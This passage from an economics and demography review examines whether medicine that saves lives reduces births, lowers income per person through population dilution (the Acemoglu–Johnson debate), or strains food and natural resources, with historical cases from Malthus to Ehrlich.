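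Bhalotra and colleagues counted children living at home, so these are falls in the number of surviving children, which implies an offset above 1. The effect is much too large for replacement to explain. Before 1937, pneumonia killed about 8 of every 1,000 infants, so a mother of 2.61 children lost about 0.02 of them to it in infancy. Even if the drugs had prevented all those deaths, replacement would have reduced births by only about 0.02 per mother.

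They argue that better survival made it less risky to delay having children. A woman who starts early has time to try again if her first child dies. If a quarter of children die, the chance that the first dies and a second survives is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%. If 5% die, that chance is just under 5%. The advantage of starting early shrinks, so more women can work first. Some of them find a career they prefer to keep, or marry too late to have children. In line with this, women's participation in the labour force rose by 2.6 percentage points. Healthier children also needed less nursing at home, which left mothers more time for work.

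The researchers found no sign that births in high-pneumonia and low-pneumonia states had been moving apart before 1937. Their results also held when they allowed for state incomes, other diseases, the New Deal and the Second World War. But the effect on the timing of births was weaker when they used pneumonia deaths among children under five instead of deaths at all ages. They attribute this to poor records of child deaths. That explanation is plausible but leaves some doubt about whether child survival was the cause.

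The drugs also made childbirth safer. In an early draft of the study, which Roodman reviewed, lower infant mortality reduced the chance of a birth by 4.3%, while lower maternal mortality raised it by 4.4%. On those figures, the drugs' overall effect on births was close to zero. The American study is good evidence that parents can respond strongly to child survival, but weak evidence that antibiotics reduced the population.

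### What newer work adds

McCord, Conley and Sachs, who produced one of the malaria-climate estimates that Roodman distrusted, have since worked on a better test. It uses changes over time in how well conditions suit malaria, so it does not depend only on fixed differences between tropical and temperate countries. They find that conditions better suited to malaria lead to higher fertility, mostly because more children die. But weather that suits mosquitoes may also affect harvests and incomes, so the test does not rule out every other explanation.

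*A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition* (Calles and Vogl, 2026) compares women born at different times in the same regions. The number of children ever born fell one for one with mortality, which matches the offset Roodman expects where couples control their fertility. But this is an association and doesn't come from a natural experiment. When Calles and Vogl considered several social changes together, women's education and the move out of farming best predicted the fall in fertility.

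### When births fell too late or too early

Critics of the idea that better child survival lowers fertility point to the timing of the declines in deaths and births. If parents respond to lower mortality, births should fall soon after deaths do. In England, the gap was more than 150 years. In France and the United States, births began to fall unusually early. Haines and Hacker, in *The Puzzle of the Antebellum Fertility Decline in the United States*, report that white Americans' fertility was falling from at least 1800 and that the number of young children per woman had dropped by a third by 1860. Historians generally date the lasting fall in American death rates to later in the century.

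The long delays are easier to explain if couples must first accept the idea of limiting their families. Until then, a child's death can affect later births only through breastfeeding and the mother's health. Couples who accept the idea can stop after fewer births when more of their children survive. Parents may also need years to notice that fewer children are dying and to trust that the change will last. These explanations make a delay understandable, but so much else can change in 150 years that a fall in births after that long is little evidence of a response to mortality.

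The early declines show that births can fall for other reasons. In France, the main reason seems to have been that women married later or not at all. More recently, fertility fell from 7.6 to 5.0 births per woman in Kenya between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, but only from 7.1 to 6.7 in Uganda. Roodman thinks Kenya's family-planning programme was probably part of the reason. There could still be an offset, since parents could replace lost children even while education or later marriage was reducing the number they wanted.

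The objection does rule out better child survival as the main cause of smaller families. Child deaths per woman in developing countries fell by 1.6 between the early 1950s and 2005–10, while births per woman fell by 3.4. If each child death prevented led to at most one fewer birth, better survival can explain at most 1.6 of those 3.4 births, less than half. Schooling, economic growth and contraception probably explain most of the rest. A medical advance that saved children without any of these other changes would reduce fertility much less than the historical trend suggests.

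### Lives saved after the childbearing years

How far a fall in births offsets the lives saved depends on whose lives they are. When medicine saves young women or makes them healthier, births tend to rise, so the population grows by more than the number of people saved. Saving people aged 75 does not prevent an interruption in nursing or the loss of a young child whom parents might replace, and it gives parents no reason to change how many births they plan as insurance against a child's death. The children of 75-year-olds are also mostly past having babies themselves.

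The offset at that age is therefore about zero, even in a country where every couple plans its family carefully. Longer lives might still affect births indirectly, for example if healthy grandparents provided more childcare or if people who expected to reach 100 waited longer to have children. The studies of child mortality cannot show how large these effects would be or whether they would raise or lower the number of births. A forecast for a treatment that mainly saves old people should not include an offsetting fall in births.

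## Did the sudden mortality declines of the 1940s and 1950s make countries poorer?

In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate fell from 20.3 per 1,000 people in 1946 to 14.3 in 1947. Frederiksen, who studied the episode, notes that others credited malaria control. *Contextualizing public health interventions in eliminating endemic diseases* (Wisden, 2024) says that DDT, an insecticide that kills malaria-carrying mosquitoes, arrived in 1946. Penicillin and other new drugs reached poor countries at about the same time, so these years are the closest past parallel to a sudden burst of new medicine.

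If births stay the same, a fall of that size adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly population growth. A population that had been growing by 2% a year would then double in 27 years instead of 35. Births in Ceylon did not fall to offset the lives saved, and even rose for a time. *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?* (Ashraf, Lester and Weil, 2009) uses 1953 birth rates that imply more than five children per woman.

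Researchers disagree about how much DDT contributed to the fall in mortality. Langford (1996) compares three estimates of its share in the decline between the years before 1946 and the years up to 1960. Newman put it at 42%, Molineaux at 27% and Gray at 23%. Meegama objected that Newman had overstated the effect, because malarial areas also gained disproportionately from other postwar improvements. Langford criticises all three estimates for ignoring a significant fall in mortality in the early 1940s, before spraying began.

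Even by the highest estimate, other causes account for more than half of the fall. Other improvements in Ceylon could have changed incomes as well as death rates. Economists cannot use one country's history to separate the effect of those improvements on incomes from the effect of lower mortality, so they have compared many countries.

### Comparing 47 countries

The best evidence that saving lives can hold back incomes comes from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Disease and Development* (2007). They studied 47 countries in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania over two periods, 1940 to 1980 and 1940 to 2000. They left Africa out of the main comparison because it has no reliable life expectancy figures for 1940.

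Comparing health with income directly would mislead, because well-run countries tend to become both healthier and richer. Acemoglu and Johnson needed a cause of better health that did not depend on a country's own success, and they found one in the dates of the great medical breakthroughs. For each country, they took the death rates in 1940 from 15 infectious diseases, including tuberculosis, pneumonia, malaria, measles, cholera and smallpox. They then set the death rate for each disease to zero from the decade of the worldwide breakthrough against it, and added up the results:

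predicted mortality = sum over the 15 diseases of (1 − I) × D

D is the country's death rate from a disease in 1940, and I is 0 before the breakthrough against that disease and 1 afterwards. Suppose that in 1940 a country lost 200 people per 100,000 to tuberculosis and 20 to malaria. Its predicted mortality from these two diseases is 220 per 100,000 in 1940 and zero once streptomycin and DDT exist, whether or not its government buys either. The size of the predicted fall therefore depends only on its 1940 death rates from these diseases.

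Predicted mortality was a good guide to actual changes in life expectancy. An average-sized fall in predicted mortality was associated with a gain of about 10.5 years in life expectancy, while the average actual gain was 17 years. Before 1940, life expectancy, population and income had not been growing faster in the countries that would later benefit most than in other countries.

Antibiotics probably matter more to the results than DDT does. Between 1940 and 1960, the average country's yearly deaths per 100,000 people fell from 177 to 27 for tuberculosis and from 208 to 62 for pneumonia. Malaria deaths fell by just under 20 per 100,000.

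The table splits the countries into those with larger and smaller predicted falls in mortality. The multiples compare 1980 with 1940 for a typical country in each group and come from Acemoglu and Johnson's averages.

| | Larger predicted fall | Smaller predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in 1940 (years) | 39.7 | 59.4 |
| Life expectancy in 1980 (years) | 62.9 | 72.5 |
| Population, as a multiple of 1940 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
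| Total output, as a multiple of 1940 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Output per person, as a multiple of 1940 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Output per person more than doubled in the countries whose health improved most and grew even faster in the others, so neither group became poorer in the ordinary sense. The dispute is about whether output per person in the first group would have grown more without the sudden fall in deaths.

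Acemoglu and Johnson used predicted mortality to isolate the part of the rise in life expectancy that came from the new medicine. They estimated that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by about 1.7% by 1980 and 2% by 2000. Total output rose by only 0.3% to 0.4%, and output per person fell by 1.3% to 1.5%. Output per person of working age fell by about as much, so having more children to feed does not fully explain the loss.

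The 1980 estimates imply that a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 made a country's population 97% larger than it would otherwise have been, its total output about 14% larger and its output per person about 41% lower. The estimate for total output is imprecise, and Acemoglu and Johnson could not rule out a 1.5% rise in output for each 1% rise in life expectancy.

### Why extra people can lower income per person

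If twice as many people work the same fields with the same tools, the harvest grows but does not double. Economists call this dilution, because each worker has less land and capital to work with. Acemoglu and Johnson describe it with a standard model of production. Leaving technology aside, it is:

Y = H^a × K^b × L^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is total output, H is labour adjusted for skill and health, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is land. The exponents are the shares of national income that go to labour, capital and land. If labour's share is a third and the number of workers doubles, output rises by only 26%, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26, so output per worker falls by 37%.

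A larger workforce also saves and invests more, so the capital stock eventually grows. The next table shows the model's results for a doubling of the population, first with the old stock of capital and then after investment has fully caught up. It leaves out any benefit from healthier workers.

| Land's share of income | Capital's share of income | Change in income per person at first | Change after investment catches up |
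|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | −37% | −29% |
| 10% | 30% | −24% | −9% |
| 0% | 30% | −19% | 0% |

The remaining loss in the last column comes entirely from land, which, unlike machines, people cannot make more of. In an industrial country, where farming is a small part of the economy, that loss is close to zero, and healthier workers could push income above its old level. A poor farming country could lose income for much longer, though how far its harvests can grow is a separate question.

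This model can match Acemoglu and Johnson's estimates only if land receives a third of national income and better health does almost nothing for productivity or schooling. They accept that a third is a large share and regard the weak response of total output as a potential puzzle. Studies of individuals find that healthier people learn and earn more, so the true loss was probably smaller than 41%.

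### Did poor health in 1940 cause the slow growth?

If one country had healthy children in 1940 and another had sick ones, the first would have productive workers twenty years later. The second would have gained many years of life expectancy from antibiotics by then, but its workers would have grown up before the drugs arrived and would still suffer the effects of childhood illness. Its economy would grow more slowly, and anyone who compared gains in health with gains in income might wrongly blame the antibiotics.

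Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, argue that the 47-country comparison was flawed because it did not account for life expectancy in 1940. Countries with the lowest life expectancy that year gained the most afterwards (a correlation of −0.97), and their economies also grew more slowly. When Bloom and colleagues added life expectancy in 1940 to a simple comparison that did not use predicted mortality, larger gains in health were associated with faster growth.

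Bloom and colleagues could not show that the gains caused the growth. Once they controlled for life expectancy in 1940, predicted mortality no longer helped predict which countries' health would improve, so they could not use it to separate cause from effect. An earlier version, also titled *Disease and Development Revisited* (Bloom, Canning and Fink, 2009), did find a positive effect, by assuming that initial health and later health gains affect income equally. But the effect turned negative if incomes had closed less than about three-quarters of their initial gap by 2000. The simple comparison implied that one extra year of life expectancy raised income by 5% to 15% over 60 years. Bloom and colleagues suspect that figures this large partly reflect other advantages of healthy countries, such as education.

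In a first reply, again titled *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2009) objected that researchers cannot use predicted mortality while controlling for life expectancy in 1940, because the method relies on comparing countries that were healthy in 1940 with countries that were not. They also pointed out that 40 or 60 years should be long enough for slow benefits to appear, since children saved in the 1940s were in their fifties by 2000.

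In a second reply, *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) controlled for life expectancy in 1900 instead. The estimated effect of 1% more life expectancy on income per person up to 1980 shrank from −1.3% to −0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate up to 2000 shrank from −1.4% to −0.9%. They also subtracted the largest delayed benefit that studies of individuals could justify, and the estimates stayed negative.

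The first of these tests partly supports the critics. If the effect up to 1980 was −0.1%, a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 lowered income per person by only about 4%, with a range of uncertainty from a loss of about a third to a gain of about a third. There is therefore better evidence that the new medicine failed to make countries richer within a few decades than that it made them much poorer.

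Hansen and Lønstrup (2013), in *The Rise of Life Expectancy and Economic Growth in the 20th Century*, support Acemoglu and Johnson with a better design. They added data for 1900 so they could compare each country's growth in 1900–40 and 1940–80. They tested whether growth slowed after the breakthroughs in countries with a lot of infectious disease, relative to those countries' earlier growth and to changes elsewhere. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as better government, that made some countries both healthy and fast-growing.

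Hansen and Lønstrup found that when life expectancy grew by an extra 10 percentage points over 40 years, population grew faster and income per person grew by about 20 percentage points less, or roughly half a point a year. Predicted mortality still predicted gains in health after they controlled for initial life expectancy, contrary to what Bloom and colleagues had found with fewer dates. But only 35 countries had income data for 1900. Hansen and Lønstrup also used the same 1940 disease records as the original study, so their result strengthens its finding but is not independent of it.

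### Had births already begun to fall?

All these estimates assume that longer lives affect income in the same way everywhere. Cervellati and Sunde (2011), in *Life Expectancy and Economic Growth*, dropped that assumption. They divided the same 47 countries by whether their birth rates had begun a lasting decline by 1940. A country counted as having started if its life expectancy was above 50, its birth rate was in sustained decline and it had fewer than 30 births a year per 1,000 people. All three tests divided the countries the same way, into 22 that had started and 25 that had not.

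In the 22 countries, longer life expectancy strongly raised income per person and slowed population growth. In the other 25, it sped up population growth and reduced income per person, although the effect on income was often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The contrast held when Cervellati and Sunde replaced predicted mortality with measures of climate, geography and suitability for malaria.

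The overall result could be negative because the countries where births had not begun to fall gained more years of life than the others but had slower income growth. A single line drawn through all 47 countries slopes downward, even though income rose with life expectancy among the countries where births had begun to fall.

In the 25 countries, the pressure from population growth lasted for decades. Deaths fell from about 20 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 10 in 1970, while births hardly changed until 1960 and fell substantially only after 1970. Population growth rose and then slowed, and by 1990 it was back to about its 1940 rate. Cervellati and Sunde also find that rising life expectancy made a country's births more likely to start falling.

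The effect could turn positive after that point because parents with fewer children can pay for more schooling, more women can take paid work, and less of the economy depends on land. But the finding that longer lives slowed population growth in the 22 countries is hard to accept as a direct effect, because that would require a fertility offset well above 1, which Roodman's review found to be rare. Predicted mortality may be correlated with some other difference among these countries. Dividing countries by fertility convincingly explains where dilution occurred, but it is less convincing as a measure of how much richer longer lives made the other countries.

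### How long would a loss last?

Ashraf and colleagues modeled a single economy instead of comparing countries. They based the model on studies of individual workers and families, suddenly raised its life expectancy from 40 to 60, and compared its income with that of the same economy with no change in health.

They assumed that better health eventually makes workers about 15% more productive. Under their assumptions, people already alive when health improves get only half of that benefit, because some of the damage from childhood illness is permanent. Children born afterwards also spend about 0.4 years longer in school. Fertility falls gradually over 50 years, from 5.2 births per woman to 3.7, until the population is growing at its old rate again. They also assumed that land receives 10% of national income.

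Population growth rises from 1.5% a year to 2.5% in the first decade. After 15 years, there are 79 children and old people for every 100 people of working age, up from 69. The saved children then enter the workforce faster than the economy can equip them, and after 30 years each worker has about 10% less capital. Income per person is up to 5% lower than it would have been, and takes about 35 years to catch up. After 50 years it is 6.5% higher, and in the long run about 15% higher.

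The result depends heavily on how fast births fall and how much the economy relies on land. Each middle row of this table changes one assumption.

| Assumptions | Years until income per person catches up | Long-run effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 35 | +15% |
| Fertility adjusts in 25 years | 20 | +18% |
| Fertility adjusts in 75 years | 45 | +13% |
| Land receives 20% of income | 50 | +6% |
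| Land receives 30% of income | Never | Negative |
| Most favourable combination | No loss at any point | +25% |
| Least favourable combination | Never | Negative |

In the least favourable combination, income per person is 13% lower after 40 years, a much smaller loss than the 41% implied by Acemoglu and Johnson's estimates. Part of the gap comes from population growth. When life expectancy rises from 40 to 60, the population is 36% larger after 40 years in the model, compared with 97% in their estimates. To reach 97%, Ashraf and colleagues had to raise fertility by 24% at the moment deaths fell and keep it there, and income per person still fell by only 20%.

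They suggest two explanations. Better health may have raised births directly, as malaria control did in Sri Lanka. Or the countries with the most infectious disease in 1940 may have had high or slowly falling fertility for unrelated reasons, in which case the method wrongly counts population growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of medicine. Either could be true, but the second would also make the estimated loss of income too large.

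The model has its own weakness, because Ashraf and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, how quickly fertility would respond. They acknowledge this and call existing estimates of the response remarkably imprecise. If fertility never fell enough to bring population growth back to its old rate, the pressure on land would keep building and the recovery could fail.

### What survives the dispute

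A sudden fall in deaths can leave less land and capital per person in a country where births stay high. Population grew faster in such countries after 1940, and none of the stronger tests shows that the fall in deaths raised income per person within 40 years. The evidence does not support a permanent loss of income, except perhaps where farming dominates the economy and births are very slow to fall.

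The size of the temporary loss is uncertain, but the smaller estimates are more believable. A loss of 41% by 1980 would mean growth was 1.3 percentage points lower every year for 40 years, and it would require a larger increase in population than the fall in mortality can explain. A loss of 5%, the largest in Ashraf and colleagues' main case, equals about two and a half years of growth at the 2.1% a year that the poorer countries in the sample achieved. People in those countries gained about 20 years of life in return. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves think the new medicine greatly improved welfare there.

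The loss of income also depends on whose lives are saved. Acemoglu and Johnson (2006), in an early version of *Disease and Development*, warned that their results might not apply to HIV, which kills adults in their most productive years. Ashraf and colleagues removed one disease at a time from a model of Zambia, where life expectancy was 37 in 2001. In the model, ending tuberculosis, which mostly kills people of working age, raised income per person even in the short run. Ending malaria, which mostly kills young children, lowered it at first and raised it by only about 2% in the long run.

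Few countries still resemble Ceylon in 1946, because births have begun to fall in most of the developing world. Another sudden improvement in medicine would therefore occur in conditions closer to those in Cervellati and Sunde's 22 countries. The risk that population growth will leave fewer resources per person is greatest in places such as Chad, Mali and Somalia, where families have not clearly begun to shrink. Governments there could shorten the period of lower income by opening their economies to foreign investment. In Ashraf and colleagues' model, income per person in an open economy is 5% above its old path after 35 years, while in a closed economy it has only just returned to that path. They also recommend wider access to family planning, and enough teachers and schools for the children who survive.

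## Did saving lives exhaust food and other natural resources?

When a population outgrows its farmland, income per person falls unless farmers can get more from each field. Since Malthus, several writers have predicted that farmers would fail to do this, and that people whom medicine saved from disease would go hungry. Some of these predictions were specific enough to check.

### Malthus on the smallpox vaccine

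Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, the year of Malthus's first essay on population. In a later edition, Malthus wrote that he felt "not the slightest doubt" that other diseases would kill more people if vaccination wiped out smallpox and people went on marrying as often as before.

Malthus reasoned that food limits how many people a country can hold. Suppose a country can feed ten million people and has 300,000 births a year. Once its population reaches that limit, it must also have 300,000 deaths a year. If smallpox caused 30,000 of those deaths and then disappears, other causes must kill 30,000 more people. Malthus compared diseases to channels that drain a stream, where blocking one sends more water through the others.

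He set no date, and he allowed that this outcome could be avoided if farming suddenly improved, which he did not much expect, or if people married less and had fewer children, which he thought likely.

For a few years, events in Glasgow seemed to fit Malthus's prediction. The physician Robert Watt reported in 1813 that measles was killing many more of the city's children as smallpox killed fewer. But the population of England and Wales doubled from 9 million in 1801 to 18 million in 1851 without a lasting rise in the death rate. Malthus's arithmetic was sound, but it depended on a limit to the food supply, and that limit kept rising as farmers grew more and merchants imported more grain. Later in the century, couples also began to have fewer children.

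### Vogt and Hill on disease control

The ecologist William Vogt revived the argument in *Road to Survival* (1948), just as DDT was reaching poor countries. In *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb*, Desrochers and Hoffbauer (2009) cite an estimate that Vogt's book reached 20 to 30 million people. They are hostile to Vogt but quote him at length, with page numbers.

Vogt thought that saving people from malaria did not help them if they would then "die more slowly of starvation". He attacked health campaigns in El Salvador, India and Puerto Rico, and thought a high death rate could be an asset to a poor country. The conservationist Aldo Leopold held similar views but mostly kept them private. *Pestered with Inhabitants* (Powell, 2015) describes unpublished manuscripts in which Leopold criticised food and medical aid to developing nations.

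Most of Vogt's predictions had no deadline. He expected living standards to fall, and thought the United States, which then had about 150 million people, would be better off with 100 million. It now has about 340 million and produces more than four times as much per person as it did then. Death rates fell in the three places whose health campaigns he attacked, and none of them suffered starvation on the scale he feared.

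He was more specific about China, where he expected extensive famines "within the next few years". The deadliest famine on record began there in 1959 and killed perhaps 30 million people. Its main cause was government policy. Officials seized grain based on inflated harvest reports and moved farm workers into steelmaking. China now feeds more than twice as many people as it had then, so the famine did not mean the population had outgrown what the land could feed.

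According to Desrochers and Hoffbauer, Fairfield Osborn's 1948 bestseller *Our Plundered Planet* warned of more conflict and bloodshed if the world reached three billion people by the middle of the twenty-first century. The population reached three billion in 1960, far sooner than he had expected, yet food supply grew faster than population.

The physiologist A. V. Hill treated the question more carefully in a 1952 address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, reprinted in his *The Ethical Dilemma of Science and Other Writings* (1960). India then had 360 million people and was adding 5 million a year. Malaria killed about a million Indians a year and tuberculosis half a million. Hill estimated that fighting these and other diseases would add another million people a year, raising population growth from about 1.4% to 1.7%. Yet India's planners thought even a huge national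 effort could barely restore the miserable pre-war standard of food and clothing by 1956.

Birth rates had fallen in countries that grew richer, but Hill also thought India could not find the resources to grow richer until population pressure eased. He asked, "Are we justified in doing good when the foreseeable consequence is evil?" He did not advise doctors to withhold treatment, and he gave no date for a disaster.

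India's population grew even faster than Hill's figures implied, by more than 2% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and is now about four times as large as in 1952. But its grain harvest rose more than sixfold, from about 50 million tonnes in 1950–51 to over 330 million in 2023–24, and fertility fell to about two children per woman. India's food supply kept up because harvests began to rise quickly while families were still large. Hill had been more accurate eight years before his address, when The Spectator (1944) reported his conviction, on an official visit to Delhi, that science could end famine in India.

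In an address to American specialists in tropical medicine, Russell (1951) quoted a safer prediction: "Death rates must rise or birth rates must fall." Over a long enough period, this follows almost from arithmetic alone, since no population can grow forever. Vogt and others wrongly assumed that death rates would rise before birth rates could fall.

### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich gave the clearest dates for mass starvation. In a 1967 magazine article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in vast famines between 1970 and 1985. His 1968 bestseller predicted that the famines would come in the 1970s. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he added that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase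 in the world death rate".

Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed perhaps a few million people in the 1970s. That is a terrible number, but only a few per cent of even 100 million. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people in 1968 to about 10 in 1985.

Ehrlich was especially pessimistic about India. In *The Population Bomb*, he and his wife Anne wrote that they could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. India had added about 160 million by then and reached 200 million a few years later, without mass famine. By the end of the 1970s it was growing nearly all its own grain.

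The forecast was wrong, and Ehrlich made it just as great famines were becoming rare. He was projecting forward from a period when they were common. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda lists six famines in the 50 years before the book appeared (Econlib, 2014). China's famine of 1959–61 killed roughly 1,000 of every 100,000 people in the world. Famine deaths worldwide fell to a few million in the 1970s and probably stayed at or below that level in each of the next three decades. In the 2010s they totaled 1.1 million, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), or about 15 of every 100,000 people over the whole decade.

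Ehrlich still has defenders. World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* criticizes some obituaries for ignoring the hundreds of millions of people whom famine has affected in recent decades. But Ehrlich predicted deaths, and far more people go hungry than die of hunger. His defenders also can't easily argue that his warning prevented the famines he predicted by prompting governments to act, because he wrote that they would happen "in spite of any crash programs".

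### Why harvests outgrew population

Between 1961 and 2021, the world's cereal harvest grew faster than its population. The table gives rounded figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and, for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, the Global Carbon Project.

| | 1961 | 2021 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 3.1 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Cereal harvest (billion tonnes) | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
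| Cereal harvest per person (kg) | 285 | 390 | 1.4 |
| Land under cereals (million hectares) | 650 | 740 | 1.1 |
| Cereal yield (tonnes per hectare) | 1.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (billion tonnes) | 9.4 | 37 | 3.9 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions per person (tonnes) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

Farmers used only about a seventh more land for cereals but got three times as much from each hectare. The average food supply rose from about 2,200 calories per person a day to just under 3,000. These averages include wasted food and don't show the large differences between countries, but they rule out the general shortage that Vogt and Ehrlich expected.

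Much of the improvement came from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through developing countries from the 1960s. Traditional wheat and rice plants have long stems, so they fall over when a lot of fertiliser makes their heads heavy. Breeders produced short-stemmed varieties that stay upright and put more of their growth into grain. India's wheat harvest rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

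The economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated in 2021 that the new crop varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They calculated that introducing them ten years later would have left income per person in those countries 17% lower in 2010, and their population 223 million larger. By their estimates, better harvests slowed population growth, whereas Malthus would have expected them to speed it up.

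The new crops needed far more nitrogen than manure could supply. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from air and natural gas, and without it the world could probably feed only a little over half its present population. Trade and aid helped when harvests failed. In 1966, after a severe drought, India imported about 10 million tonnes of grain, mostly from the United States. As families became smaller, the growth in food supply needed to keep up with population fell from 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1% now.

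### What the extra people cost the environment

Larger harvests came with environmental damage. The Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world has lost 420 million hectares of forest to other uses since 1990, mostly farming. Agriculture uses about 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells. In Punjab, where the Green Revolution succeeded early, farmers pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it. Erosion and salt have damaged soils on every inhabited continent. In 2019, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction.

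Population growth and rising consumption both contributed to all of this, and for carbon dioxide we can estimate how much each added. If emissions per person had stayed at their 1961 level while the population grew as it did, yearly emissions would have risen by 15 billion tonnes. If the population had stayed the same while emissions per person grew, yearly emissions would have risen by 5 billion tonnes. They actually rose by about 28 billion. The other 8 billion came from the two together, because the additional people also emitted more per person than people did in 1961.

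On these figures, population growth looks like the larger cause, but the calculation uses average emissions for everyone. An average American emits about seven times as much as an average Indian, and populations grew fastest in countries where people emit little. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for about a fifth of world population growth since 1961 but produces less than 3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

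Diet also affects how much farmland a country needs. In *False Prophets of Doom*, edgyoptimist points out that most of the world's maize goes to animal feed. A country can therefore need more farmland because its people eat more meat, even if its population stays the same.

Medicine caused only part of the population growth. Heuveline estimated that a quarter of the people alive in 2000 owed their existence to falls in mortality since 1950. If these people had been average emitters, they would have produced a quarter of that year's carbon dioxide emissions. Most lived in poorer countries, so their share was probably much smaller.

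### Do natural resources still limit living standards?

In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (2026), the economist Kevin Kuruc tests the worry about natural resources by asking how much people would gain from a smaller population. He measures the importance of these resources by the share of the world's income that goes to their owners.

The owners of all natural resources together have received only 2.5% to 7.5% of world income over the past 50 years. In the United States their share is now below 1%. If farmland were so scarce that people were close to starving, landowners would receive much of the world's income, because people would spend nearly all their income on food, shops would pay farmers high prices, and farmers would pay high rents.

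From these shares, Kuruc estimates that a 1% fall in world population would raise income per person by about 0.05% through this channel. In rich countries, the population would have to shrink by well over a quarter to raise income per person by 1%. By the same rule, 10% more people would lower world income per person by about 0.5%. That is far less than the losses in the last section's model of poor farming countries, where a third of income could go to land. Kuruc warns against applying his argument to a population much larger than today's, because other resources might then become scarce.

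An earlier test also used prices. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but the combined price of the metals fell after inflation, and Ehrlich lost. Simon was partly lucky, since he would have lost the bet in many other decades of the twentieth century. Kuruc's shares are better evidence because they cover 50 years and every resource that has an owner.

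Kuruc argues that changes in birth rates alter the size of a population too slowly to affect climate change much this century. About 75% of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 were born before 2026, so 10% fewer births from now on would make the 2050 population only 2.5% smaller. Most of that 2.5% would have been children in 2050, and children emit less than adults.

Kuruc and his colleagues also simulated a world in which fertility rises at once to replacement level in every country where it is now lower. The world's population in 2100 is 17% larger than in their baseline, but by 2200 the extra warming is still less than 0.1°C. Their baseline has almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100, so this result does not come from assuming a rapid end to emissions. If heavy emissions continued throughout the twenty-second century, the extra people would add at most a third of a degree, in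 a world already 6°C warmer.

Medicine can affect resource use sooner than a change in the birth rate can. An adult whom a new drug saves this year goes on driving, heating a home and eating meat this year, so Kuruc's point about timing applies fully only to births. But lower mortality can enlarge a population only so quickly. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if medicine prevented half of all deaths, annual population growth would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, and emissions per person can change by more than 0.4% in a single year.

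Kuruc adds that a larger population has more taxpayers to share fixed costs, such as those of building a sea wall or removing a given amount of carbon dioxide from the air. He also suspects that older electorates care less about the distant future. He calls these indirect arguments speculative. A treatment that mainly saved old people would provide more taxpayers only if those people kept working, and it would make the electorate older.

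### What prices leave out

Ecologists can reply that the market price of a resource shows how easily people can get it now, not how long it will last. A farmer who is draining an ancient aquifer has cheap water until the well runs dry. Wild species and a stable climate have no owners who collect rent, so they hardly appear in Kuruc's figures, however much people depend on them. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), in *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, are more hopeful than Kuruc about population decline, which they think may reduce pollution, deforestation and the loss of species.

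Kuruc argues that rules protect shared resources better than small populations do. Small bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some very populous countries have cleaned up their air and water. But he accepts that population size still matters once a rule sets a limit. If the oceans can supply 80 million tonnes of fish a year, eight billion people can have 10 kg each, but ten billion can have only 8 kg. Voters may find a strict limit harder to accept when each person's share is smaller.

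Schade and Pimentel (2009), in *Population crash*, argue that humanity has not escaped famine. By their count, half the world's people are malnourished, even though soil, water and energy have been plentiful and fairly cheap. That count includes people who get enough calories but lack protein, vitamins or minerals, so it covers a much broader problem than famine. If people go hungry while food is plentiful, the main cause must be poverty, war or bad government. But their evidence does show how little protection the poorest would have if food became scarce and expensive.

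Harvests may not keep up as they have in the past, because modern farming depends on supplies that can fail. According to edgyoptimist, the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 interrupted 20% of the world's fertiliser supply, because so much of it is made from the region's natural gas. Heat and drought could also slow the growth of yields, and breeders may not find another improvement as large as short-stemmed wheat.

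The world is also better placed to feed a growing population than it was in 1968. The population growth rate has more than halved, and in a shortage people could eat some of the grain now fed to animals or made into fuel. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa use little fertiliser and harvest less than two tonnes of cereals per hectare, under half the world average. Existing methods could increase their harvests a great deal. Until that happens, a sudden fall in child deaths there would put more pressure on food supplies than the same fall anywhere else.

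## Does defeating a disease fill hospitals or empty them?

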